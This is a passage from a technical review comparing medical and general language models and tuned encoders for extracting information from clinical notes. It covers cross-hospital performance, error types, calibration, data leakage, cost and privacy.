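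Gemma 4 31B, a newer general model and the leader in April 2026, brought a much larger gain. It beat MedGemma on 39 of the 42 tasks, by an average of 8.4 points, and scored 50.5 on iCorpus to MedGemma's 39.9. Newer models may have been trained on more of these public datasets, although Wu and colleagues found that most of the tasks did not appear to be in the training data of the models they checked.

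Including five worked examples in the prompt helped medical models in particular. OpenBioLLM 8B's overall score rose from 14.2 to 33.1, and MEDITRON 70B's rose from 15.7 to 32.1. MedGemma reached 52.0, the fifth-best result with examples. Wu and colleagues suggest that examples compensate for training on too narrow a range of tasks, often answering medical questions. They also point out that many medical models are built on outdated base models and were trained more on research papers than on health records, and that several return fewer valid answers.

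### Me-LLaMA and continued pretraining

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) provide some of the best evidence for medical training in *Me-LLaMA*. They continued pretraining Llama 2 on 129 billion tokens, then tuned it on about 214,000 medical instructions. Only 5% of the added pretraining text was clinical notes. Another 75% was biomedical papers and abstracts, and the rest was general text, included to preserve what the model had already learned.

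The Me-LLaMA evaluation covered 12 datasets for named entity recognition, relation extraction, question answering, classification, summarization and logical inference. After task-specific tuning of every model, Me-LLaMA 13B beat Llama 2 13B on 10 of the 12, and Me-LLaMA 70B beat both Llama 2 70B and MEDITRON 70B on 9. As in the Japanese pairs, both sides had the same kind of tuning, but these results favor medical training more. The counts cover all six kinds of task, so they are only partly evidence about extraction.

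Without task-specific tuning, the chat version of Me-LLaMA 70B beat the chat version of Llama 2 70B on 11 of 12 datasets. But Xie and colleagues report that both medical LLMs and GPT-4 did poorly at extracting entities and relations zero-shot. Their answers were often too wordy or imprecise, and some were missing.

General models then overtook medical ones. Llama 3.1 70B scored 39.1 on BRIDGE, compared with 32.3 for Me-LLaMA 70B. Ronaghi and colleagues found that the general-purpose Qwen3 30B beat Me-LLaMA 13B on most measures of classification and text generation, but they did not test extraction in that comparison, and Qwen3 is the larger model. Catching up would take a lot of compute, since training the 70-billion-parameter Me-LLaMA models took more than 100,000 GPU hours and developers would have to repeat the work on each new base model.

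Pretraining on clinical notes may help extraction more than pretraining on papers. GatorTronLlama, the best model in *A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction*, was further pretrained on clinical text and has a newer base model than Me-LLaMA. Medical pretraining may therefore still help when the base model is recent and the training text resembles the notes a hospital wants to process.

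### Gains on question answering

Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, report the most favorable recent results for medical models. They tested 61 LLMs on 30 medical benchmarks in May 2026. The benchmarks include some information extraction, but they acknowledge a heavy lean towards answering single questions. The table shows the win rate, a weighted average of how often a model beats the others, on benchmarks whose answers software can check.

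| Medical model | General counterpart | Medical win rate | General win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.378 | 0.321 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.502 | 0.461 |
| AntAngelMed 100B | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.552 | 0.500 |
| Baichuan-M3 235B | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.598 | 0.603 |

Four of the five medical models beat their general-purpose counterparts. The exception, Baichuan-M3, did better than its counterpart on open-ended questions, at 0.568 against 0.516. Two of the wins are less certain. Elsewhere, the same paper gives win rates of 0.489 for AntAngelMed and 0.487 for Ling Flash, which would leave almost no gain. Baichuan-M2's lead over Qwen2.5 32B may come from reasoning before it answers, which Qwen2.5 32B does not do. The newer general-purpose Qwen3 30B, which also reasons, was level with Baichuan-M2 at 0.559.

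Baichuan-M2 is another example of these gains carrying over poorly. It beat Qwen2.5 32B on Medmarks, but on the 42 BRIDGE tasks it was nearly 5 points worse on average. Differences in grading may explain part of the reversal. Warner and colleagues noticed that medically tuned models more often ignored instructions about format, so they wrote a grader that accepts the letter of an option, its full text or both. Software that loads drugs and doses into a database cannot accept such variation in format.

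The 2026 studies of continued pretraining also tested question answering. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained three general models on 7.3 million German medical web documents and tested them on four sets of German medical exam questions. The average score rose from 49.7% to 56.3% for Mistral 7B and from 59.1% to 64.9% for Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 71.9% to 73.5% for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The larger model probably had less to learn from the new text, and it scored higher before medical training than either smaller model did afterward.

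A second study, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026), followed eight Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters through the same kind of training. An LLM judge compared their free-text answers with those of the original models. The judge's preferences reached 90% of their final gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on exam questions took 3.5 billion. Scores for clarity and helpfulness levelled off early, but factual accuracy kept improving until the end, so the models could sound medical before gaining much medical knowledge. The difference in speed fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), with only six models available for the direct comparison.

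Continued pretraining also made the models worse at following instructions. In the first study, Doll and colleagues partly restored this ability by merging each model's weights with those of the original, but the merged models sometimes mixed languages and wrote longer answers. Both problems would be more serious in extraction than in conversation, because an extracted entity has to match the words of the note and extra words use up the output limit.

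## Do test scores hold for other hospitals and languages, and what errors do they hide?

Tuned models usually score lower on notes unlike the ones they trained on. In two studies from 2025 and 2026, models tuned on public texts lost 9 to 26 F1 points (out of 100) on hospital-style notes, and tuning on local notes recovered much of the loss. An F1 score also does not show which kinds of mistakes a model makes. When doctors checked the output of two Gemini models in 2026, they found 231 missed items and only 14 invented ones. Researchers have hardly measured how much current models' extractions from hospital notes vary between runs, or how much leaked test data inflates scores.

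### Why notes differ between hospitals

Hospitals use different record systems, templates and abbreviations, and treat different patients. One hospital's template might produce "Fever: neg. Cough: +", while a doctor elsewhere types "no temp, coughing since Tues". Tuning strengthens any pattern that predicts the annotators' labels, including ones that have nothing to do with medicine. A model tuned on the first kind of note can learn that a plus sign marks a symptom, which doesn't help it find symptoms in the second kind.

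Doctors at the university hospital in Bern often group a patient's risk factors in one section instead of listing each as a diagnosis. A model tuned there might learn to depend on that grouping, according to *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models*. However, a tuned Mistral model with 24 billion parameters scored only slightly lower on US notes, with a macro-averaged F1 of 0.88 on 250 discharge summaries, compared with 0.92 on Bern notes.

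The mix of illnesses varies too. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) counted 29 conditions in notes from two US hospitals. Some of the differences arise because the first set of notes describes patients on admission and the second covers whole hospital stays.

| Condition | National Institutes of Health (NIH), 180 notes | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston, 200 notes |
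|---|---|---|
| Solid tumor without metastasis | 38.9% | 16.0% |
| HIV infection | 6.1% | 0.5% |
| Deficiency anemia | 7.8% | 41.0% |
| Blood loss anemia | 0.6% | 26.5% |

The mix of patients can change a score even if the model reads every note equally well. Suppose a model finds 90% of true cases of blood loss anemia and wrongly reports it in 5% of patients without it. Of its reports, 87% would be correct at the Boston rate of 26.5%, but only 10% at the NIH rate of 0.6%.

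The accuracy of prompted models can also depend on which illnesses the notes cover. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* covers Japanese primary care notes, about 80% of which mentioned COVID-19. The tuned model's F1 was 0.90 on the COVID-19 notes and 0.89 on the others, while the F1 of the prompted model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell from 0.89 to 0.74. Only 31 test notes were about other illnesses, so the comparison is rough.

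### Disease names in Japanese notes

Shimizu, Nishiyama and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Cross-Hospital Deployment of Natural Language Processing Systems*, tested whether models tuned on published case reports could find disease names in hospital-style notes. Privacy rules make real notes hard to obtain, so ten doctors from different institutions each rewrote the same ten exam-style cases in the style they use at work. The 100 notes show how writing varies between doctors, but none describes a real patient.

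The team tuned a Japanese BERT and a Japanese version of Llama 3.1 8B on 80% of one type of text. They tested both models on the remaining 20% and on all of the other type, then swapped the two types and repeated the experiment. GPT-4o received the annotation guidelines and one labelled example. The scores are exact-match F1.

| Model | Case reports → case reports | Case reports → notes | Notes → notes | Notes → case reports |
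|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, tuned | 73.7 | 59.8 | 79.7 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 78.4 | 69.8 | 81.9 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4o, one example | 53.4 | 49.9 | 56.2 | 54.4 |

BERT scored 13.9 points lower on notes than on case reports, and Llama scored 8.6 points lower. GPT-4o dropped only 3.5 points but still scored well below both tuned models. Hu and colleagues found a similar result on US notes, where the LLM's lead over BERT was widest on a source that neither had trained on.

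BERT's extra errors on the notes were nearly all false positives. BERT found 70.7% of the disease names and Llama found 68.9%, but only 51.8% of BERT's answers were correct, compared with 70.8% of Llama's. BERT marked "tumor markers" and "platelets" as diseases. In a sentence reporting a hemoglobin value (Hb 8.1 g/dL) and a nutritional disorder, it marked "Hb8" and missed the disorder.

Llama's scores were fairly steady across the ten doctors, while BERT scored very poorly on some doctors' notes. Both models' scores varied more between the ten medical cases than between doctors, so unfamiliar subject matter may lower scores more than unfamiliar style.

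The scores for training and testing on notes are probably too high, because there were ten notes on each case and an 80–20 split very likely put notes about the same patient in both the training and test sets. That would also exaggerate the losses in the reverse direction, which were 24.2 points for BERT and 14.7 for Llama.

### US-trained models on notes from Pakistan

*Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* (Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues, 2026) used real records from a cancer hospital network in Pakistan. Six clinicians labelled 200 notes, one per patient, using the entity types of two public US datasets. These were the three types in i2b2 2010 (problems, tests and treatments) and the nine in the n2c2 2018 medication set.

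The team tuned four medical encoder models on either the US data or the Pakistani notes, and tested each version on both. They also prompted GPT-3.5 without tuning it. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model and entity types | US → US | US → Pakistan | Pakistan → Pakistan | Pakistan → US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron, 3 types | 83.8 | 58.0 | 78.2 | 42.3 |
| BioMegatron, 3 types | 86.6 | 71.1 | 83.3 | 57.8 |
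| ClinicalBERT, 3 types | 87.0 | 68.6 | 81.4 | 62.2 |
| BioBERT, 3 types | 86.7 | 69.7 | 83.2 | 59.3 |
| GatorTron, 9 types | 95.9 | 78.2 | 85.8 | 65.2 |
| BioMegatron, 9 types | 95.1 | 78.0 | 91.5 | 68.4 |
| ClinicalBERT, 9 types | 93.9 | 78.2 | 90.3 | 71.2 |
| BioBERT, 9 types | 95.8 | 76.6 | 91.1 | 67.8 |

Every model tuned on US data lost at least 15 points on the Pakistani notes. Tuning on local notes instead raised scores on the Pakistani notes by 7 to 20 points. This took fairly few notes, although the paper gives the share used for training as both 60% and 80%.

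A mismatch between the two datasets fits the results better than the explanation Hasheminasab and colleagues give, which is that the models reflect data from rich countries. The models tuned in Pakistan did even worse on US notes. A different team labelled each dataset, which may account for part of the mismatch.

GPT-3.5 seemed to be an exception. It scored 91.0 (three types) and 88.5 (nine types) on the Pakistani notes, compared with 76.7 and 75.0 on the US data. But its recall equals its accuracy in all four tests, which happens when software weights each label's score by how common the label is when averaging. Such an average can include the many words outside any entity. The encoders' figures do not have this pattern, so GPT-3.5's lead over them may come from the scoring. The GatorTron and ClinicalBERT results for nine types on the Pakistani notes also match to four decimal places on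 every measure, which suggests a copying error.

### Symptoms in Dutch GP notes

In *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms*, Spiero, Rijk and colleagues (2026) chose two Dutch encoder models small enough to run inside the secure systems that hold patient records. MedRoBERTa.nl has medical pretraining, and RobBERT has general pretraining. The models had to classify each of nine signs and symptoms as recorded as present, recorded as absent or not mentioned in GPs' notes on 2,000 patients with lower respiratory infections in the Utrecht region.

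With 1,600 training notes, the macro-averaged F1 was 0.74 for MedRoBERTa.nl and 0.69 for RobBERT. F1 for individual symptoms ranged from 0.46 to 0.87. Performance generally levelled off at about 800 notes, and extra notes did not improve results for the symptom of confusion. GPs had recorded confusion as present in only 1% of patients, or about 16 of the 1,600 training notes.

Prompted versions of the same models scored 0.08, and most of them gave the same answer for every note. Spiero and colleagues made these versions by attaching a text generator to each encoder and training it on machine-translated conversations between patients and doctors, so the score is weak evidence about prompting modern LLMs. They tested no notes from outside the region, and the study therefore does not show whether the tuned models would work elsewhere.

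Self-harm detection, a related task, shows how much local data a new site may need. *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* describes a system that searches triage notes. At a second hospital, its precision was 0.71 and its recall 0.73. When retrained only on that hospital's notes, it needed six years of them to match its original performance, and the researchers estimated that gathering them would take 6,320 hours of staff time. Recall also declined from late 2020, which a single check before deployment would have missed.

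In *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding*, models assigned diagnosis codes to hospital records. BioMistral's F1 was 0.754 on records from live use at one hospital and 0.620 at another with a different documentation style. BERT's F1 was 0.421 at the first hospital and 0.115 at the second.

### Errors that one F1 score merges

Mukherjee and colleagues asked 46 LLMs whether each patient had each of the 29 conditions. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B had nearly the same F1, at 70.3 and 71.2, but for every 100 true conditions, GPT-4 found 61 and added 12 false ones, while Llama found about 79 and added 42. A researcher who wants to miss as few patients as possible would prefer Llama, and one who cannot check every result would prefer GPT-4.

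Leaving out questions that a model fails to answer can also inflate its score. Qwen 1 14B gave no usable answer to 65% of the questions. Its F1 was 58.7 when the researchers left those questions out and 5.4 when they counted them as mistakes.

*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count of error types. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to turn discharge summaries into tables. Three doctors then compared samples of the output with the original text and made 13,744 judgments.

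| Error | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed item | 231 | Sliding-scale insulin is absent from a medication list |
| Wrong detail | 157 | A single dose of furosemide becomes a daily one |
| Changed meaning | 42 | A quantity in a calcium product's description becomes the dose |
| Invented item | 14 | "Stents x2" becomes coronary artery stents |
| Wrong boundaries | 10 | A passage ends before a suspected bowel obstruction |

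Missed items made up half of all the errors and invented items 3%. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* cites a review of generated clinical notes that also found more omissions than inventions. Of the 12,999 sentences reviewed, 3.45% involved omissions and 1.47% contained invented content.

Few boundary errors were counted, partly because the doctors used that category for only one section of the summaries. Boundaries are a much bigger problem on biomedical papers, where tests usually require exact spans. The doctors also left 992 judgments (7.2%) out of the accuracy figures because the source text was ambiguous. Most of these concerned drugs, and one doctor routinely chose "ambiguous" when a note didn't give the drug's strength.

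Accuracy per item also hides how many patients' records contain errors. The models got 97.2% of discharge medications right, but only 84.8% of patients' medication lists were free of errors. For past medical history, the figures were 95.2% and 72.8%.

When a system misses a negation, it can record a symptom the patient denied as present. In *MedError* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), negation was one of the three most common causes among 1,187 errors from three hospitals. The other two were failing to infer something the note only implied and failing to exclude text such as patient instructions. The errors came from rule-based and older transformer systems, so the proportions may not apply to LLMs.

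LLMs make the same kind of mistake. In the Japanese primary care study, many of the tuned model's errors involved a list followed by one shared negation, such as "Diarrhea, nausea negative", which even experts could read in two ways. *NSIDDx* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that recorded hemoptysis (coughing up blood) in a patient who had denied it. The system also turned "No remarkable family history" into hereditary fructose intolerance.

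That last error also gave the patient a disease that the note did not attribute even to a relative. Han and colleagues' Japanese test suggests that models often confuse patients' conditions with other people's, since the tuned Med42 was much worse at identifying other people's findings than the patients' own. No study seems to have measured how often current LLMs attribute a relative's illness to the patient in hospital notes. Schwethelm and colleagues' tables record whose condition each entry describes, but the doctors counted mistakes in that field together with other wrong details.

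Models can also confuse "absent" with "not mentioned". In one *NSIDDx* case, the LLM recorded seven symptoms as absent, but the patient had denied only one of them. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) measures the consequences for medical risk scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted findings from case reports, and rule-based software calculated the scores. Of 125 reports, 12.8% contained enough information to determine the HEART score, which estimates risk in people with chest pain. Treating every missing value as normal gave the right risk category in 22% of the reports.

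Some answers are scored as errors only because the reference data is wrong. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, the model's value differed from the routine hospital data in 8.6% of test cases, and a manual review found that about 7.5% of the routine data was wrong. Hu and colleagues found the same rate of annotation errors in their notes.

### Repeated runs and prompt wording

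LLMs usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Researchers can reduce this variation by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, as Mukherjee and colleagues did, so that it picks the most probable token each time.

A model can score similarly in two runs while giving different answers. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 screened the same 1,131 records twice for a literature review. It kept 261 of the 316 eligible records in the first run and 262 in the second, but its decisions differed on 94 records, including 29 eligible ones.

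Extraction results vary with the difficulty of the field. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* compares repeated sessions on trial reports. Sessions agreed on 76% of background facts for GPT-4o, 90% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 91% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but on outcomes they agreed 45%, 66% and 57% of the time, respectively. A rerun in *Text mining methods for automated data extraction from health technology assessment reports* was more stable, with 19 of 840 values changing, 14 of them in meaning.

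None of these tests used hospital notes. Li and Zhu (2026), in *Evaluating ChatGPT on Medical Information Extraction Tasks*, came closer by using medical texts, sending each one to GPT-3.5 five times. They concluded that the variation between runs could hinder its use for extraction, but newer models have long since replaced GPT-3.5. There seems to be no good measurement of run-to-run agreement for current models on hospital notes.

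The evidence on prompt wording is also thin. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) cites research on general benchmarks in which paraphrasing the instructions changed models' scores and rankings. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values* (2026) tested two prompts for heart-scan reports that differed only in the layout of the JSON template. The layout hardly affected GPT-OSS but strongly affected Mistral. A fuller test would keep the notes fixed and change one choice at a time. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) sets out such a design for discharge summaries, posing the same questions as a prose instruction, a request to quote evidence first and a questionnaire.

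### Does a model's confidence predict its errors?

If a model's confidence predicted its errors, staff could check only the doubtful items. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, calculated confidence from the probabilities p₁ to pₘ of the m tokens in an extracted phrase:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.50 give 0.79, so one doubtful token lowers the whole phrase's score.

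Expected calibration error measures how far a model's confidence scores are from its actual accuracy. Researchers group items by confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct items, and average the gaps, weighting each by group size. If a group of 100 items has an average confidence of 0.95 and 80 are correct, its gap is 0.15.

GPT-4.1's calibration error was 0.018 on US drug labels, where it was mostly underconfident, and 0.147 on chest X-ray reports, where it was overconfident. Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.085 on X-ray reports. Both models were worst on hedged findings such as "cannot exclude", with calibration errors of about 0.5 and 0.4. Scoring may explain part of the difference between drug labels and X-ray reports. Another LLM judged the drug-label items, whereas the X-ray items had to match doctors' annotations exactly, so a confident answer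 with a slightly wrong boundary counted as an error.

Shrestha and Kim then used half of the X-ray items to choose a confidence cut-off that would keep errors among the accepted items to 10%, and applied it to the other half.

| Model | Correct with almost all items accepted | Items sent for human review | Correct among accepted items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80.2% | 59.3% | 87.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.9% | 19.6% | 87.0% |

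Neither model reached the 90% target. Using the models' confidence helped somewhat with GPT-4.1, though most of its output still had to be checked. It helped very little with Llama.

Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in calibration, which is how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. In a multiple-choice test in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B was right 95.7% of the time with a calibration error of 0.123, while Llama 3.3 70B was right 95.0% of the time with an error of 0.039. MedGemma 27B was about as accurate as Gemma 3 27B, but the gap between confidence and accuracy in its worst confidence group was 0.707, compared with 0.277 for Gemma.

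Newer models may be better calibrated. In *Unknown is not normal*, Claude Haiku 4.5 stated its confidence that a finding was present or absent, with a calibration error of 0.014. Qwen3.5-9B's confidence, calculated from token probabilities, had an error of 0.048. Adjusting the confidence scores with a labelled sample reduced both errors to 0.002. But a low calibration error does not mean that confidence can identify mistakes. A model that is right 98% of the time and always reports 98% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help staff find the 2% of answers that are wrong.

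### Test data in the training data

A public test set can end up in a model's pretraining text. If the labels were included, the model could reproduce them from memory, and its score would overstate how well it handles new notes. Seeing only the unlabelled text should inflate the score less, because it does not reveal how annotators labelled it. The risk is probably greater for labelled abstracts that anyone can download than for MIMIC notes, which require approved access.

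Mukherjee and colleagues warn that some of the 46 models they tested may have trained on the MIMIC notes used in the test. Their findings about model size, family and release date did not change when they accounted for which hospital each note came from. Leakage therefore probably doesn't explain those trends, but it may still have inflated the scores.

The Pakistani study gives indirect evidence on whether earlier exposure to test data inflated scores. The n2c2 test notes come from MIMIC-III, which was part of the pretraining data for GatorTron and ClinicalBERT, so both models were probably trained on the text of those notes. On the nine-type US test, GatorTron scored 95.9 and ClinicalBERT 93.9, while BioMegatron scored 95.1 and BioBERT 95.8 without MIMIC in their pretraining data. Exposure to the unlabelled text therefore brought no visible advantage. GPT-3.5 did better on the private Pakistani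 notes than on the public US data, which is the opposite of what leakage would produce, though the Pakistani notes may have been easier.

BRIDGE also found little sign of leakage in the models it checked. A direct measurement would compare a model's scores on an old public test set and on new notes that the same annotators labelled under the same rules. No such comparison seems to exist for clinical extraction.

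## What does the gap between models mean for use in hospitals and research?

The accuracy a model needs depends on its use. An error rate that would make one patient's medication list unsafe may hardly affect a count of cases across a city. Prompted general models suit work where a person checks every record or where moderate errors average out. Tuned models suit high-volume extraction of a fixed set of fields, if the hospital can label its own notes. No published test yet supports letting either kind of model fill in a patient's chart unchecked.

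### One patient's list and a city's cases

If a model gets each drug on a medication list right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting a ten-drug list entirely right. The table gives the same calculation for other accuracies and list lengths.

| Accuracy per drug | 5 drugs, all right | 10 drugs, all right | 20 drugs, all right |
|---|---|---|---|
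| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Errors tend to cluster, because one confusing note can cause several. For the same number of errors, clustering leaves more lists entirely right than independent errors would, and concentrates the mistakes in fewer patients. The Gemini models that Schwethelm and colleagues tested got 97.2% of discharge drugs right and 84.8% of lists entirely right, which is what independent errors would produce for lists of about six drugs.

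Public-health staff who count cases do not need every record to be right. In *The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this use in Wuhan, China. They ran 12 open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 chief complaints, the short statements of why a patient came to a clinic, to extract six symptoms: diarrhea, vomiting, abdominal pain, fever, nausea and rash. Two trained raters labelled the complaints independently, with a mean kappa of 0.92.

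None of the models had task-specific tuning. The best, Qwen3 8B, had a macro-averaged F1 of 0.89, with a recall of 0.91 and a precision of 0.88. For a symptom with these rates, the model would find 910 of 1,000 true cases and add 124 false ones. The total of 1,034 would be only 3% too high, because the 90 missed cases offset most of the false ones.

Trends would also remain visible. Suppose the 1,000 cases are among 10,000 visits in one week, and cases double the next week while visits stay the same. The model's count would rise by 87%, which would still look like an outbreak. But if a symptom were rare, appearing in only 10 of the 10,000 visits, the same error rates would produce about 147 reported cases, nearly all of them false.

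Nausea was the hardest symptom in the study, and every model had an F1 below 0.5 on it except two Qwen3 models given worked examples. Qwen3 8B's score of 0.89 was the best of 36 combinations of model and prompt, all tested on the same complaints, and the model scored 0.78 and 0.82 with the other two prompts. Zhang and colleagues see potential for monitoring populations but ask for tests on live data first.

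### Labelled data, speed and cost

Hospitals and research teams have three main options. The local speeds in the table follow from Hu and colleagues' timings of BERT and LLaMA-3 8B.

| | Prompted commercial model | Tuned open LLM, run locally | Tuned encoder, run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled notes | For testing | For testing and training | For testing and training |
| Adding a new field | Edit the prompt | Label examples and retune | Label examples and retrain |
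| Time per note | Depends on the vendor | About 9 seconds (8 billion parameters, one GPU) | About 2 seconds (one GPU) |
| Main expense | Fees per token, staff to check | GPUs, technical staff, labelling | Labelling |
| Patient data | Usually leave the hospital | Stay in the hospital | Stay in the hospital |
| Main reason to retest | The vendor changes the model | The notes change | The notes change |

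Labelling is the main obstacle to tuning. *Domain-specific versus general large language models* cites a project in which a medical expert needed about ten minutes to label each document. At that rate, 500 notes would take about 83 hours. Simple entity types can require less labelling, since another study in the same review found that an encoder improved little after about 439 labelled sentences.

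The number of fields to extract matters more than the number of notes. US cancer registries record hundreds of variables for each patient, and many health systems lack the staff to label training data for all of them. In *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026) therefore tested prompts without examples, giving each model the existing official definition and coding rules for a variable.

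An open LLM can now be tuned on a consumer graphics card. The same review describes a project that used QLoRA to tune Llama 3.1 8B on one such card in 24 hours. This took about 13 GB of GPU memory, while ordinary tuning would have taken more than 140 GB. The tuned model averaged an F1 of 89.7 on three biomedical corpora but 73.5 on corpora it was not trained on.

In the cancer registry study, the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost about 45 times as much to run as the other models. It was often only slightly better than the open GPT-OSS-120b, which scored higher on two of the eight variables.

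Whether that price matters depends on the volume of reports and the staff time involved. The typical patient's selected reports came to about 36,000 tokens. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, reading them once would cost 11 cents, and reading them separately for each of the eight variables would cost less than a dollar. Registrars spend several hours on a case, so even the expensive model costs little compared with their time.

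The trade-off between accuracy and speed changes at the scale of a city. The Wuhan platform collected about 168 million outpatient records in three years, or 153,000 a day. Qwen3 8B took 3.64 seconds per complaint on one GPU, so it would need more than six days to process one day's records. The smaller Qwen3 1.7B would still need almost three days and scored 0.85. Filtering by keyword and processing complaints in batches would cut these times, but the filter would miss any complaint that uses unexpected words.

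### Privacy and changes of model

Many hospitals cannot send identifiable notes to a vendor. The Wuhan platform runs on a network without internet access, so it could only use models that run inside that network. *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)* (Posta, Figler and colleagues, 2026) lists three concerns that hold back the use of LLMs: data security, performance in several languages, and reproducibility. The CIDER system runs within an institution.

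Another solution is to remove names and other identifying details first. In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, software removed them from breast cancer records from five Korean hospitals before Claude 3.5 Sonnet processed the records. But finding identifying details is also an extraction task, and in the Lausanne hospital study a tuned encoder did it far better than the LLMs. A hospital that wants to use a commercial model may therefore also need a tuned local model to find these details.

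Running an open model locally solves the privacy problem but does not guarantee accuracy. The small open models in the Lausanne study did badly on adverse events, and in Wuhan, Llama 3.1 8B scored no higher than 0.40 on simple symptoms.

Vendors also retire and replace their models, and a prompt that suits one model may not suit the next. In the Wuhan results, the prompt that gave Qwen3 8B an F1 of 0.89 gave Qwen3 1.7B, from the same family, only 0.63. With a different prompt, the smaller model scored 0.85. A hospital that changed models and kept its prompt could have a similar drop in F1 without any error message.

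A hospital that holds a model's weights can keep the same version indefinitely, but its notes can change and accuracy can fall, as it did for the self-harm detector. Under all three options, the hospital needs a labelled set of its own notes, not used for prompts or tuning, so that it can repeat the same test after every change.

### The Portuguese case study

*Domain-specific versus general large language models*, published in July 2026, makes the most direct recent argument for encoders. It combines a literature review with a small experiment on 20 de-identified notes from Hospital de Santa Maria in Lisbon. One oncology specialist marked 149 entities of eight types in the notes, including diagnoses, drugs, doses and vital signs.

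The researchers compared MediAlbertina, a Portuguese clinical encoder already tuned for NER, with four versions of Llama with 3 or 8 billion parameters. They gave the Llama models two worked examples in the prompt but did not tune them, and they compressed the Llama weights so that everything could run on a laptop without a GPU.

| | MediAlbertina | Llama models |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, relaxed matching | 0.321 | 0.108 to 0.206 |
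| Recall, relaxed matching | 0.651 | 0.074 to 0.087 |
| F1, relaxed matching | 0.430 | 0.096 to 0.123 |
| F1, exact matching | 0.302 | 0.017 to 0.037 |
| Time for 20 notes | 79 seconds | 30 minutes to 2 hours |

The gap is too wide to be due to chance variation in the sample. The 95% interval for the encoder's relaxed F1 is 0.344 to 0.539, while the highest upper limit for any Llama model is 0.220. The encoder was also 23 to 95 times faster on a laptop.

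However, the experiment compared a tuned encoder with untuned, compressed LLMs, so it does not isolate the difference between the two types of model. The earlier comparisons suggest that tuning alone can account for a gap of this size. The software also capped each answer at 768 tokens and counted an answer as empty if it could not read the JSON after several attempts. The exact scores further disadvantaged the LLMs because the prompt asked for each entity's character position, which LLMs are poor at calculating.

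The encoder also did badly. Two-thirds of the items it marked were wrong, although it had scored 0.848 in its developers' own NER tests. The researchers had to convert its labels into their eight types by hand, so mismatched annotation rules may also have lowered its score. Because there was only one annotator, it is unclear how many of the errors were reasonable disagreements. Neither side scored well enough for use on patient records.

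The review part needs similar caution. The researchers report assessing 74 papers in full, excluding 40 and including 47, but 74 minus 40 is 34. They also left out conference papers and preprints, where much of the research on language models first appears, and did not assess the included studies for bias. They seem to have swapped the prices of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in one passage, which makes the older, cheaper model look about 30 times as expensive as the newer one.

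### What human checking catches

Researchers have tested extraction on old records far more often than in daily work. *Automated Extraction of Cancer Registry Data from Pathology Reports* reports that most published tests took place under idealized conditions, and that US registries, which have to record more than 1.9 million new cancer cases a year, still depend heavily on trained registrars.

The cancer registry study by Fuchs and colleagues is larger and more realistic than most. It covers 5,939 patients with seven types of cancer at a health system in North Carolina. The researchers compared the output of five LLMs with entries professional registrars had already made.

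| Type of variable | Result for the best models |
|---|---|
| Few possible values, such as tumor grade or stage | F1 about 0.80 |
| Many possible values, such as the exact site of the tumor | F1 about 0.77 |
| Dates of diagnosis and first treatment, exact | About 55% correct |
| The same dates, within 30 days | About 85% correct |

A date that is right to within a month may be enough to find candidates for a clinical trial, but a registry needs the exact day. Other failures would create work for staff. GPT-OSS-120b failed about one in four attempts to return its answer through the required software tool, so the researchers had to change its prompt. When the reports did not contain the answer, the larger models usually left the field blank, but the two smallest were more likely to guess, and a plausible guess is much harder for a registrar to spot than a blank.

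Real use would probably be harder than this test. To shorten the input, the researchers kept only reports from 60 days before to 365 days after the diagnosis date in the registry, but a registrar starting a new case would not have that date yet. The study also included only patients who received their diagnosis and first treatment in the same health system. Fuchs and colleagues recommend using LLMs to suggest values to registrars, not to replace the registrars.

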